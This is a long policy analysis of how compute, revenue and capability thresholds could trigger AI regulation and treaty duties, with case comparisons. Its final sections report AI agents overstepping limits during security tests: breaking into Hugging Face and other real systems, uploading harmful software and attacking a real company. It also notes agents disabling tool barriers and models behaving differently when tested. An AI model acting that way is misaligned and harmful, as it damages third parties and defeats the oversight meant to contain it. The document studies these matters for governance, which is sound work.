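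Most treaty proposals set a lower first threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found first thresholds ranging from 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, in a plan by the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may develop models. Tolga Bilge's draft also has a third, above which nobody may develop them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares further proposals, including plans by Scher, Al Ramiah and Aguirre and another by Miotti.

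| Law or proposal | Threshold in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risks |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 (all enacted) | 10²⁶ | Transparency and reporting duties, strictest for developers with revenue of at least $500 million |
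| Miotti and Wasil (two proposals) | 10²¹ | Regulation |
| | 10²⁴ | Development only by a multinational consortium |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Development only by a joint laboratory |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Licence from a national regulator |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Development only if evaluations allow it |
| Scher | 10²² | Licence or monitoring |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ | Ban |
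| Aguirre; Miotti (another plan) | 10²⁵ | Licence or monitoring |
| | 10²⁷ | Ban |

At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10²¹ operations costs about $700, so a treaty with that threshold would cover students and hobbyists. Heim and Koessler advise instead that stricter duties go with higher thresholds. A very low threshold gives a wide margin of safety, which matters to people who think one uncontrolled model could be fatal, but it requires an inspectorate large enough to enforce it. Scher's plan would regulate computing clusters with as few as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

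The treaty proposals provide for updates to the compute threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Heim and Koessler suggest a review every couple of months, which suits a regulator better than a conference of states.

### What the count misses

The first problem is growth in the number of models above a fixed threshold. In July 2024, only one model available in the EU had been officially reported as passing 10²⁵ operations, and outside estimates added a handful more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, with between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. No model had passed 10²⁶ when Biden signed his order. Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and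 more than 200 by 2030. Rules written for a few exceptional systems would then apply to hundreds, many of them far behind the most advanced.

Distillation causes the opposite error. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates a trillion tokens of training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text requires 8 × 10²³ operations. Training a 20-billion-parameter student on it requires another 1.2 × 10²³. The total is 9.2 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the European threshold, even if the Commission counts generating the text as well as training the student. The student inherits much of its teacher's behaviour, but its total excludes the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the teacher. New York's act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them.

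Developers can also make a model more capable after training by using more compute to answer each question. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, or tries many answers and picks one. If a model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token reply, it uses 200 times as much compute on the question, but its training total does not change. Ansari suggests, with illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or samples repeatedly. None of the rules he surveyed attaches any duty to compute used at run time. Caputo raised the same problem in January 2025, when he thought that gains from larger pre-training runs might be ending. The problem remains even if those gains continue, because a training threshold does not count compute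 used at run time.

A single compute threshold works least well for specialised models. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology, such as those that predict protein structure, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and by July 2024 one model had probably crossed it. The state laws kept only the general threshold. Restoring the biological one would not solve the problem, because data quality matters more for these tools and the evidence for scaling laws is thin. A lower threshold would therefore cover many laboratories without reliably identifying the dangerous work.

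### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of a threshold. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, the threshold only selects models for examination. Evaluations and risk assessments then determine which safeguards a developer needs, and a developer whose model turns out to be harmless can drop the precautions. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that small companies would be worse off if regulators abolished the threshold and relied on tests of dangerous capabilities. Every new model would then need an expensive evaluation, and thousands of those evaluations would be of models that obviously could not do the harm. Other filters, such as the number of users, work only after release.

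Using compute as a first filter handles over-inclusion well. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to run some tests and write a report, which is tolerable for a company that has just spent tens of millions of dollars on training. The approach doesn't solve under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second filter. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold helps, but the Commission must first find out that such a model exists and why it matters. Transformer suggests covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, which it concedes is "a bit of a fudge". That would also require somebody to measure capabilities, which is the difficulty that compute was supposed to avoid.

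The filter is most reliable for the purpose Transformer gives it, finding capabilities that no model has yet shown, because these have tended to appear first in the largest models. Once a capability is known and other developers are reproducing it cheaply, training compute is a poor indicator of who has it.

### Thresholds that follow the leaders

A relative threshold covers any model whose training compute is at least a set fraction of the largest run when the model is released, so it adjusts automatically as the largest run grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would capture about 15 models a year, and one at roughly a third would capture about 7. These counts stay fairly stable over time, so an institution could plan its staffing around them, though the margins of error are wide.

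A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run ignores how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. Suppose the largest run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. A new model trained with 10²⁶ operations is in scope. A year later the largest run has grown fourfold and the threshold is 2 × 10²⁶, so a new model trained with 10²⁶ operations is exempt, even though better algorithms have probably made it more capable than the first. One company's enormous run could exempt most of its competitors from supervision. The regulator must also know the size of the largest run, which a company or an army may keep secret.

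European law already mixes the two approaches. The AI Act uses a fixed compute threshold as a proxy for "high impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler infer that the threshold should change as the most advanced models improve. Maldonado similarly describes the right of rebuttal as a chance to show that a model is less capable than the leading ones. On that reading, a model that could help a novice make a weapon might leave the strictest category because newer models could help more.

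*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) drops compute from the definition and covers systems whose performance on general tests is no more than a year behind the best. This includes distilled and reasoning models that do well on the tests, but a model still leaves the category once it falls more than a year behind.

Another way to keep a compute threshold current is to adjust the compute count for better algorithms. "Effective compute" expresses a model's performance as the amount of training compute that older methods would have needed to reach it. Companies use this measure internally to decide when to run safety tests. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers disagree about which performance to measure and because publishing the figures could reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals.

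### Company size and spending

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 of 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. As computing prices fall, a fixed spending threshold allows more compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and it buys twice as many every 2.1 years. The threshold therefore continues to exempt small developers without updates, but the capability developers can reach below it grows even faster than the compute, because algorithms also improve. New York also included a $100 million minimum at first, but removed it in March 2026.

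The three state laws now use the developer's revenue instead, and reserve their strictest rules for frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Accountants already measure revenue, and large firms can afford auditors and safety staff. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product on sale would escape the strictest rules even if it trained a model as powerful as any competitor's. The problem would be more serious in a treaty, because a government laboratory may have no customers.

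## Triggers based on measured capabilities

A capability threshold is a trigger based on what tests show a model can do. It is more directly tied to danger than a threshold based on training compute or revenue, because a model that can help someone build a weapon exceeds it however little the developer spent on training.

Regulators could in principle set a limit on risk itself, as aviation authorities do when they specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But aviation authorities have long records of how aircraft fail, and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that nobody has such records for frontier models. The brief treats capability as a compromise, easier to measure than risk and more directly tied to harm than compute. Most developers with a safety policy have chosen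 this approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies by the evaluation group METR, found that most describe dangerous levels of capability, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

### From a harm to a duty

Anyone who writes a capability threshold has to start from a harm, such as an epidemic begun by one person with an undergraduate science degree who makes and releases a known pathogen. Analysts divide the project into stages, such as obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it, and work out where such people usually fail. If they mostly fail at the laboratory bench, because written instructions leave out what trained biologists learn by practice, then evaluators should test whether an AI model can guide a beginner through procedures that go wrong.

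Evaluators then test the model. They can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they substitute harmless tasks that need the same skills. The cheapest test is a set of questions that the model answers alone. An uplift study, which measures how much better people perform with the model than without it, is slower but more informative. Researchers give some novices the model and others only the internet, then compare how many succeed.

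Someone must then set the score that counts as crossing the threshold. If 6 per cent of the internet group and 12 per cent of the model group succeed, the model has doubled the success rate but added only six percentage points. That result would trigger a rule set at "twice the baseline" but not one set at "ten points more". Which rule is better depends on the harm, including how many people would attempt it. Six points would mean 60 more successful attacks a year if 1,000 people made an attempt, but fewer than one if ten people did. The rule also has to allow for chance. In a trial with 50 people in each group, those percentages would be three successes against six, a difference that luck could easily produce.

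The last step is the duty, which may be to filter dangerous requests, guard the weights against theft, delay release or stop training.

### How the companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are voluntary. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, such policies nonetheless became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The table gives the decisive wording for two dangers.

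| Company | Help for people with little training or money | Automation of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or brings "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress |
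| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | High level: equals a skilled mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical level: full automation, or a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | "Uplift in reference scenarios" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or full automation of any of its AI research teams at similar cost |

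The novice thresholds depend on words that each company has to interpret. OpenAI does define severe harm, as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. But none of the three thresholds includes a test score. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed the threshold. Google combines test results with expert judgement. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff weighs the evidence and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject the advice. The policies describe the harm, the ability and the company's duty, but leave most of the testing and scoring to be decided for each model.

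Uplift also depends on what the novice would have had otherwise. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. Anthropic, in a separate threshold for novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. Fixed baselines matter because models improve in small steps. If evaluators compared each new model only with those already available, each release might add little, even though ten together could add a great deal.

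Google does consider the market later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may then take into account that a rival's model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. This is realistic, as the history of computer export limits suggests, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard the others have to meet.

Anthropic changed its commitments for a related reason. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does,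 however, promise to follow the recommendations in some circumstances where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, and an international rule could provide that confidence.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also define risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter's standard of risk management goes far beyond what the industry was doing. But *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) points out that each company sets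 its own tiers. Two signatories can therefore follow the same procedure and set different tiers.

### Two thresholds that models reached in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons at first described a model that could "significantly help" certain groups create and deploy them. In April 2026, according to Bello, the company acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.7 met this wording "under a very literal reading", but judged that it did not pose the risk the threshold was meant to address. In May the company revised the threshold, explaining in the policy's change log that the new version would track the danger better (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold now covers models that can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Notes to the text suggest that this means perhaps hundreds of such specialists in the world, a team with millions of dollars, and consequences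 at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

The new wording is more precise, and the old wording may well have been over-inclusive in Schuett's sense. But the company bound by the threshold rewrote it a month after conceding that a model met its literal terms. Bello quotes the French non-profit CeSIA as concluding that a safety floor isn't a floor if each laboratory can move it. An outsider cannot easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one when nobody else has to approve the change.

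OpenAI's threshold for cyber capabilities led to more visible action. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that after several days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. Because of this doubt, the company isolated the testing environments, restricted network access, monitored the model's reasoning and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements.

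OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra had crossed the capability threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, it produced an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

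One of the two alternative conditions for the Critical level is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI declared that its model had reached this level, though it could have argued otherwise, since a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many".

OpenAI had more latitude over what the trigger required it to do. The *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI held back some of the work, restarted a large training run on 28 August once new security requirements were in place, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Meanwhile, it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new monitoring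 added about 20 per cent to the computing bill, a cost that a less cautious competitor could avoid.

### The list inside the trigger

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sort their capability thresholds by domain, even though such thresholds seem to offer an alternative to mandates divided by domain. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement. Google has levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, manipulation and AI research. Anthropic's thresholds include two for chemical and biological weapons and one for research in fields that could disrupt international security.

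To set a capability threshold, somebody first has to think of a particular harm, and evaluators then derive from it an ability to test for. A capability trigger therefore depends on a list of harms and has the same weakness as every export control list. If nobody has listed a harm, there is no test for it, so a model can acquire the ability to cause it without crossing any threshold.

OpenAI is unusually open about how it chooses which dangers to track. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure it. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be new, in that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost without frontier AI. These criteria keep the list short enough to test, but they exclude harms that build up slowly from millions of ordinary uses and dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI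 also keeps a second list of dangers that it studies but has not given thresholds of their own, including nuclear weapons and the ability to act for long periods without human direction.

Companies can also remove dangers from their lists. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* records that the company now handles persuasion through its usage rules and investigations instead of through the framework. Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model with an exceptional ability to change people's beliefs might therefore cross a threshold at Google but not at OpenAI.

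Other dangers do not fit the headings well. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) urges governments to prepare for rapid advances that affect cryptography and for the design of dangerous materials. A model could find a mathematical way to break a common form of encryption without attacking any computer, so it might not meet OpenAI's definition of a critical cyber capability.

The EU code partly addresses this with a catch-all, like those in export law, that requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. A catch-all works only if somebody notices the danger, and the code relies on the developer to do so. Anthropic's research threshold has a similar gap, since it mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. The company reasons that AI research is easier to assess and that faster AI research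 could soon bring on the other dangers.

Companies can revise their lists quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while Wassenaar's members needed four years to correct one entry on hacking tools. If states adopted a common list, no company could change it, but revisions would be much slower.

### A single measure of general ability

An institution might avoid the list by measuring a model's overall capability. The best-known measure is METR's, which times human experts on software tasks and then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds 50% of the time. Bello reports that in May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, or roughly two working days. METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its tasks. If a treaty had set its threshold at one working week, no one could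 then have shown whether a model had crossed it.

The measure is also less general than it appears, because its tasks all come from software. Any index averages a set of tests, and somebody has to choose the tests and their weights. Take an imaginary index that gives equal weight to five fields. A model that scores 50 in each field has an index of 50. A specialised biology model that scores 95 in biology and 5 in the other four has an index of

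(95 + 4 × 5) ÷ 5 = 23.

A threshold of 40 would cover the generalist but miss the specialist, even though the specialist is much better at biology. The list is still present in the index's weights, but it is harder to see there.

Autonomy is a more promising candidate, since a system that can carry out long projects without supervision could do harm in many fields. But a measure of autonomy doesn't capture the help a model gives a human attacker, and evaluators have disagreed about how to apply it. In 2024, according to Bello, researchers at Fudan University in China found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had.

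General measures are more useful as alarms. A sudden jump could require a developer to search for unlisted dangers, though it would not show which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic's threshold for automated research already includes such an alarm, which is triggered if the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities doubles and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. In the company's example, if compute and better algorithms normally amount to a ninefold increase in scale each year, a doubled rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold (9²) increase.

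### A word for the highest threshold

"Superintelligence" is the name of a threshold on a general scale. Bello cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who uses it for AI that is smarter than humans across the board, and she thinks current systems have not yet reached that level. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 instead defines "Super Intelligence" as everything the term "artificial intelligence" covers, and the US government has pressed other governments to adopt the new name. In October the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee issued a statement that used "advanced intelligence technologies" instead of either term.

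Bello objects that if every AI system is already superintelligent, the word can no longer set a threshold for closer checks. A carefully drafted treaty could avoid this problem, because negotiators can define a covered model by its test results, whatever they call it, and the order doesn't change the legal meaning of artificial intelligence. Looser political commitments are more vulnerable. Under the order's definition, a pledge not to build superintelligence without proof of safety would cover a spam filter, and a government that disliked the pledge could dismiss it as absurd.

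### What the tests have found

The best evidence on laboratory uplift comes from a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, researchers assigned 153 novices to work with large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, or with the internet alone. The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together imitated reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from copies of its genes.

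The completion rate was 5.2 per cent with the models and 6.6 per cent with the internet alone. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In the pooled estimate, a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

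That range matters because small gains can compound. If a 1.4-fold gain applied independently to each of five necessary tasks, the chance of completing all five would rise by

1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 times.

The tasks in a real project are not independent, since a careful person tends to do well at several of them. The trial found nothing close to a fivefold rise in the completion rate. A rise that large would have been visible even with so few participants, but a 50% rise could easily have gone unnoticed. The trial is therefore evidence against dramatic uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a smaller effect.

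The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, similarly reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus when they had a model's help.

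A threshold based on written work would have covered the models of 2025, but one based on completed laboratory work would not have. The laboratory test is closer to the harm, because an attacker has to make something. But the trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. Companies that release a model every few months will not wait that long. OpenAI plans to use automated tests for frequent releases and to check them against occasional deeper studies. An international body would probably have to do the same, and accept that its quick tests may exaggerate what a novice can do in a laboratory.

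The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use. Tests can be simpler than real work, and their questions may have leaked into the training data. Models may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model, because they find only the abilities they manage to draw out. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A successful attack on a hardened browser proves that a model is capable of it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used poor tools.

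This asymmetry makes the burden of proof important. OpenAI took its first precautions with Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. If a treaty applied whenever evaluators could not rule out a dangerous ability, it would cover more of the dangerous models, but as tests became too easy it would cover nearly every new model. A treaty that required proof of the ability would give developers less reason to test thoroughly.

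### Testing before training ends

Critics object that capability tests come too late because the model must already exist. By then a thief could copy the weights, and the developer's own staff may already be using the model. The test itself can also cause harm. In the incident that gave Constantin's article its title, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

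Developers can reply that they don't have to wait for the finished model, because they can test the copies they save at intervals during development, known as checkpoints. Google assesses models at various checkpoints and sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that staff have time to respond. The EU code also provides for lighter tests at points that a developer sets in advance, for instance by time or training compute.

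The interval between tests has to be smaller than the gap between the alert level and the dangerous level. Suppose a model at the alert level would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, and the developer tests after every fourfold increase. A model just below the alert level at one test will have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, so it will still be below the dangerous level. If the developer tests only after every tenfold increase, the model can pass both levels between two tests.

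Anthropic's early policy had a sixfold margin, which proved hard to apply in practice. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It had also finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

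Testing at checkpoints therefore shortens the delay but does not remove it, and it doesn't help before the first test. Security that must be in place when training starts needs an earlier trigger, such as planned compute.

### What an international body would need

In September 2026, leaders called for an institution that could convene states at capability thresholds, but they did not say who would determine whether a model had crossed one. Bello argues that states cannot act together on a threshold if they have not jointly defined it and do not know that a model has crossed it.

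Governments would first have to agree on tests. The opposite verdicts from Fudan and Shanghai show that a shared phrase such as "self-replication" is not enough. Microsoft proposes compatible specifications for evaluations, common standards of evidence, qualifications for evaluators and joint exercises. Governments would then recognise one another's assessments where the requirements and methods were equivalent, as ICAO members have long done with aviation certificates that meet its minimum standards. Joint exercises seem the best place to begin, because two institutes that test the same model and get different answers can trace the disagreement to the tools, the tasks or the passing score.

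Access to unreleased models is harder to arrange. The more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 came from an internal model that outsiders could not use. Bello cites a warning by Bengio and co-authors that systems that automate AI research will first be used inside companies, perhaps without anyone outside knowing. Existing rules often apply only to released models. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them. Microsoft wants governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release, which would be a large step but would still miss a model that its developer never meant to release. To cover such models, the duty to notify would have to begin with internal use or at a stage of training.

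Outsiders can carry out assessments inside a company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Because OpenAI set up the scheme, the pilot is better evidence that access is practical than that the assessments are neutral.

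The EU code goes further and commits signatories to independent external evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independence depends on funding as well as access. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. An international evaluator would need a budget that doesn't depend on the companies it examines, and staff from more than one of the states that compete in AI. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

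Finally, the body would have to keep sensitive findings secure. A detailed report on how a model helped novices with a virus could also help an attacker, which is why the trial's organisers had biosecurity and national security experts authorise publication. Published test questions also stop being useful once they enter training data. States could publish the harm they want to prevent, the ability that triggers a duty, and the duty itself, while keeping the tasks and detailed results confidential. A developer would need enough access to check the result for its own model, and the classified American test does not give outsiders that access.

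Announcing that a model has passed a capability threshold is sensitive, even without further details, because it reveals to rival governments who is ahead and to thieves whose weights are worth stealing. The state that hosts the developer may therefore want to delay the news at the time when other members most need it.

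## Which risks each rule catches and misses: six cases

A rule can cover an AI system on paper and still apply too late, or depend on a fact that nobody is in a position to see. Comparing the five kinds of rule on the same six cases shows where this happens. For the comparison, each rule needs a definite form:

- Sector: a body regulates how people use AI in one field, such as health or employment.
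- Purpose: a treaty forbids work on weapons, whatever tools it involves.
- List: exporters need a licence for any item that fits a technical description.
- Compute: developers must report, test and secure every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
- Capability: developers must restrict a model once tests show that it has one of several listed abilities.

In the table, a rule applies early if it puts a duty on somebody before the system can do the harm. It applies late if the duty arises only after somebody misuses the system or the harm happens.

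| Case | Sector | Purpose | List | Compute | Capability | Who would have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model that could help with a biological weapon | No | Late | Early, for foreign access only | Early | Early, if tests find the ability | The developer's testers |
| Specialised biological model trained with little compute | Early, if the field includes research software | Late | Early, if listed before publication | No | Early, if anyone has to test it | A university laboratory, or later a DNA supplier |
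| Break-ins during security tests | Late | No | No | Early, through general security duties | Early, but the tests caused the harm | The developer, from its records |
| Small open-weight model with last year's frontier ability | No | Late | No | No | Early, if somebody tests it before publication | The developer before release, anyone afterwards |
| Model used only inside its developer for AI research | No | No | No, except for foreign staff | Early, if duties start with training | Early, if duties cover internal use | The developer's staff |
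| Harm from ordinary use | Early or late for hiring, unclear for companions | No | No | No | No | Somebody who compares many users |

### A general-purpose model that could help with a weapon

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon (*System Card*, 2026). It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

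A frontier developer knows before training starts that it will use more than 10²⁵ operations, so the compute rule applies first and requires the developer to test the model. The capability rule takes effect if the tests reveal the ability, which can happen before release.

A health regulator would have authority over the model only where a hospital or clinic used it, and would have no reason to ask it about pathogens. The ban on biological weapons covers an attacker's project from the start, but the police or an intelligence service must find the attacker before the ban can be enforced, and the model may have helped by then. An export control can apply before release, but it restricts only foreign customers, so a domestic attacker would have full access.

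Which risks the capability rule catches depends on where negotiators set the threshold. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on the subject, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic placed its model above one threshold and below another. The two statements are compatible, but if a treaty referred only to "dangerous biological capabilities", governments could cite whichever statement suited them.

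### Biological design models

A biological design model works on molecules instead of ordinary language. It may, for example, propose a protein that binds to a target on a cancer cell. Other models predict how a mutation will change a virus.

Epoch AI collected 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024. For the few biological models with an estimate of training compute, the figure ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would have missed all of them. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that compute for leading protein language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year. If that continued, the largest would go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ in

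log 10 ÷ log 3.7 ≈ 1.8 years.

Even then the threshold would be a poor guide to danger, since data matter more than compute for these models.

Few of these models have safeguards. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95 per cent of the frontier language models in its collection and 1.4 per cent of the rest. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), part of the difference arises because a biological model cannot recognise a user's intent and refuse a harmful request, as a language model can, so its developers have to rely on outside controls such as access restrictions.

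Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the makers of the genome model Evo 2 did with certain viral sequences. But if they publish the weights, someone else can train the model further on the missing data.

A lack of safeguards matters only for tools that could do serious harm. An index described in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", its highest level of concern, and another 15 "Amber". Bengio and colleagues report matching proportions and add that 61.5 per cent of the most worrying tools, which would be eight of the 13, were fully open source. About half the tools received neither rating, so a rule covering every biological model would mostly burden harmless research.

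A capability rule suits this case if it covers specialised models and names abilities such as predicting which mutations help a virus evade immunity. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), endorsed by organisations from the United States, China, Russia and India, proposes capability thresholds for both general-purpose and biological models. It also suggests assessing a biological model's risks before development begins, and considering limits on open access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. A control list that named such data would identify dangerous models better than a count of operations would.

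Deciding who would apply the rule is harder. Universities produce most of these models, and only 2.5 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's collection had a documented risk assessment. A small laboratory may have no one who knows how to conduct one. According to RAND, no global observatory is dedicated to monitoring these tools, and RAND is building one to assess new tools as they appear. A sector body that employs biologists could do the same work with legal authority if its mandate covered software as well as laboratories.

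General-purpose agents make this case harder to separate from the previous one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that neither shows when tested alone. An agent can choose the tool, prepare its inputs and interpret the results for a user who could not do so unaided. RAND tested seven frontier agents on choosing suitable tools, and the forum reports that agents can already do the early steps. It also cites experiments suggesting that barriers built into a tool are not enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

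A capability rule would therefore have to require tests of the combination. If those tests missed something, a company that makes DNA to order might still notice a dangerous sequence, but only after somebody had designed it.

### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026 Anthropic found that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but an error in the test environment, built by an outside company, left a live connection.

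One model uploaded harmful software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. A third, which Anthropic had never released, stopped when it identified the system as real, but continued in most reruns.

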